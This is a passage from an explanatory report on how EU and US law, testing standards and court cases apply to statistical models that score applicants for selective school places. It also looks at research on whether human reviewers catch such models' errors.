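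Those two tests can conflict. A supplier could argue that an R² of 0.33 is the state of the art for questionnaire data, and a parent could reply that it isn't good enough for allocating places when recent marks predict results far better. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy, and the technical standards that should fill in the details are late.

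The Act is more specific about documentation, requiring suppliers to report a system's accuracy both overall and for the groups of people it will be used on, and to explain why their measures of accuracy suit the system. The training data must also represent the people and setting the model is meant for, which would count against using a model from one country unchanged in another. But suppliers of AI systems for education check their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve a model before schools use it.

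The people overseeing the system must also be able to understand its limits, override it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. A school must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, and must tell students that the system plays a part in the decision. A public school must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system. A student who is seriously affected by the decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

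The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027 because standards and national regulators were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A state school system that bought a model in 2027 could use it for almost three years before the duties applied. The postponement provision does not mention the right to an explanation, but that right depends on the high-risk classification, so it may have little effect before December 2027.

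### When following a score counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that are authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. A state school system would normally need such a law. Under the GDPR's preamble, decisions of this kind should not concern a child, though regulators do not treat this as an absolute ban.

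In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA and the bank could both avoid responsibility.

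The case was about credit, but its reasoning would probably also apply to a ministry or software company that scores applicants for schools. If schools almost always follow the score, the ministry or company has made the decision, even if the school formally issues it.

National courts have also examined what human reviewers actually did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's closure of drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their role had been little more than symbolic. European regulators' guidelines similarly require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

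In 2020, Ofqual maintained that its formula made no automated decisions because teachers and exam-board staff took part, according to an August statement by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. An EU court following the SCHUFA ruling might well disagree, since teachers supplied the rankings but had no say over the calculated grades. The UK has since relaxed its own rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most solely automated decisions as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

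A second EU ruling, in February 2025, covered explanations of automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the check had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

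In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to make the contract exception easier to use. The change would matter less to a state school system, which would usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Even when Article 22 does not apply, the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and its use to be fair. The Norwegian objection to the 2020 International Baccalaureate grades was based on these principles.

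### American testing standards

The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing. The Standards are not law, but American courts and agencies often consult them.

A central principle is that a test is valid only for particular uses. AERA's *Position Statement on High-Stakes Testing* (2000), based on an earlier edition of the testing standards, calls for evaluating each high-stakes use separately. By that logic, evidence that a score helps identify struggling districts doesn't justify using it to choose students.

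Under the Standards, test developers should also report the standard error of measurement in the same units as the scores, both overall and near any cut-off used for selection. If a test sorts people into categories, developers should estimate how many would be placed in the same category if they took it again. Scores should be more precise when the consequences are more serious, especially if a decision is hard to reverse, but the Standards leave the minimum acceptable precision to professional judgement.

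Under Standard 12.10, a decision with a major effect on a student should consider "not just scores from a single test but other relevant information". ETS quotes this rule in its guidance on California's state tests and says schools may use results from the state's test for English learners in placement decisions only alongside other measures, such as grades and teachers' recommendations.

The rule on multiple measures is unclear about what counts as a separate measure. *Test Debate* (Olson, 2001) described a dispute over this question. A supplier might claim that each of a model's 24 inputs counts, but if most of them describe a student's family, they provide little evidence of what the student can do.

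It's also doubtful whether the Standards cover a model based mainly on students' backgrounds. They define a test as a way of collecting a sample of a person's behaviour or performance, and a record of parents' education is not such a sample. The Standards therefore apply to such a model only by analogy.

A revision of the testing standards may settle this. AERA announced the committee responsible in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). At sessions during AERA's 2026 meeting, AERA and NCME members discussed major changes proposed for the chapters on how people use tests, including in education. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI and machine learning. NCME's *Testing Standards* still presents the 2014 edition.

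### Federal rules and Colorado's new law

American federal law has no equivalent of the AI Act. Around 2000, as more states began to require tests for graduation, the U.S. Department of Education published a guide to high-stakes testing. The department's main guidance on AI, a July 2025 letter, is much less specific. In it, the department allows schools to spend federal grants on AI for uses such as tutoring and career advice, and asks them to keep educators in charge and be open with parents, but sets no requirements for accuracy.

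The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 lets parents inspect their child's school records and ask for corrections. A parent could use it to fix a wrong address or a missing mark, but not to dispute a judgement based on correct records.

Civil rights law bans intentional racial discrimination in schools that receive federal money. After the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, a public school system would take a serious legal risk by including race in a selection model, even to improve the model's calibration. Challenging a model for its unequal effects has also become harder. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate.

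Some states go further. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it on 14 May 2026, less than two months before it was due to take effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's new law covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions, including those about educational enrolment and opportunity. Like the SCHUFA ruling, it can therefore apply even when a person makes the final choice. It mainly requires that people be told when such technology contributed to an adverse outcome. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), adverse outcomes include decisions that materially reduce someone's access to an opportunity. Suppliers must also document their system's intended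 uses and limitations.

Colorado's new AI law drops much of the earlier one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it removes the requirement for impact assessments. Suppliers also no longer have to tell the users of their systems about known discrimination risks or summarise the training data, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

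The law's duties apply to people "doing business" in Colorado, so they may not cover public schools. The state attorney general must issue rules on the disclosures by 1 January 2027. The federal government may challenge the law. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to contest state AI laws and singled out Colorado's earlier one.

### The Houston teachers' case

The US Constitution also requires public bodies to provide due process before they take away a person's liberty or property. The best-known case about an unverifiable score in education concerned teachers rather than students. The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS. A teacher's rating was roughly the average difference between their students' actual test results and the results predicted from the students' earlier tests. The district used low ratings as grounds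 for dismissal.

SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not check their own scores. The district also did not correct individual mistakes promptly, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

In May 2017 a federal court in Texas ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. Teachers with contracts had a protected interest in their jobs, and they could not meaningfully contest a score without enough information to verify it. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

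However, the court rejected the teachers' argument that the ratings were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissal. It reasoned that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools that work only modestly well. A public body can therefore win a due process case even if its scores are weak, as long as everybody can check them, but it can lose over accurate scores if nobody can.

Students can rely on some of the same protections. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a public school must give students notice and a chance to respond before suspending them. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), a federal appeals court held that Florida could not deny students diplomas because of a test unless the test covered what schools had taught. But American courts have generally not recognised a right to a place at a particular selective school. The argument from Houston would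 therefore be stronger for a student removed from a programme because of a score than for one denied entry.

### An invented proposal for 100 selective places

Suppose a school system wants to fill 100 selective places from 1,000 applicants using a model that has an R² of 0.33 and relies mainly on family background. No single school system would face all the rules above, but together they show what a careful regulator, court or testing expert might ask for.

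| Requirement | Main source | What R² alone provides |
|---|---|---|
| State the model's accuracy and justify the measure | AI Act | The figure, but no reason for using it |
| Report accuracy for different groups | AI Act | Nothing |
| Report error near the cut-off | Testing Standards | Nothing without the spread of scores |
| Show that the score suits this decision | Testing Standards | Part of the evidence |
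| Explain one applicant's result | GDPR, AI Act | Nothing |
| Let applicants check and contest the result | GDPR, US due process | Nothing |

The system would first have to measure accuracy among its own applicants, because restricted range may make R² lower for them than for students in general. It would also need error rates by family background at the cut-off it plans to use.

An applicant predicted to score about 574 points, right at the cut-off, could plausibly score anywhere from 414 to 734 and has only about a one in four chance of being in the top tenth. Readers given only R² would not see this uncertainty.

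A consistency check could also mislead. In the earlier example, 31 of every 100 selected students lost their places when one model was swapped for another that was equally accurate. Yet about 94 percent of all applicants would get the same decision from both models, because most would not get a place under either.

The system would need to compare the model with selection on recent marks or an entrance test to show that the model suits the decision. After the community-college trials, the system should also have evidence that the selected students benefit from the places.

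Applicants would need to know that a model affected the decision, which facts it used and how those facts changed their result. A rejected applicant might learn from an honest explanation that the same answers would have earned a place if their parents had been better educated. Such an explanation might satisfy the law, but it would also be a reason not to use the model.

An appeal could easily correct mistakes in the data, but that would leave most of the model's errors in place. Applicants would need a way to submit new evidence, such as recent marks or a test result, to someone who can award a place.

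The right to appeal will have little effect unless the school also holds back places for that person to award. The model would miss about 63 of the 100 strongest applicants. If they all appealed and proved their ability, the school would have to find that many more places or withdraw offers it had already made.

### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Many of these rules rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that human oversight can then make a flawed system look legitimate.

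From 2014, Polish public job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. This was partly because they lacked time and feared having to answer to supervisors. It's hard to believe that the system was right more than 99 percent of the time, though the low figure doesn't prove that staff should have intervened more often.

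Other studies are more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the system show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had information independent of the faulty score.

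In experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people whether a school should keep a teacher on (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one of the three experiments, they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether from an algorithm or an expert. That pattern did not appear in a later experiment with 1,345 civil servants. It took place soon after a national scandal over wrongful accusations of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made participants more careful.

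People can also trust a model too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), asked people to predict high-school students' results on a standardised mathematics test. Participants could use a model whose predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentile points. They were much more willing to use it if they could adjust its predictions, even by a few points. If a school lets reviewers make small changes to a model's predictions, they may therefore become more comfortable with the model without catching its large errors.

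Reviewers' knowledge of the student probably matters as much as how far they trust the score. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs has little basis for spotting an exceptional student whom the model missed. Seeing the student's recent marks or written work improves the chances, but reading them takes time. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 900 rejected applicants in the invented example would take 150 hours.
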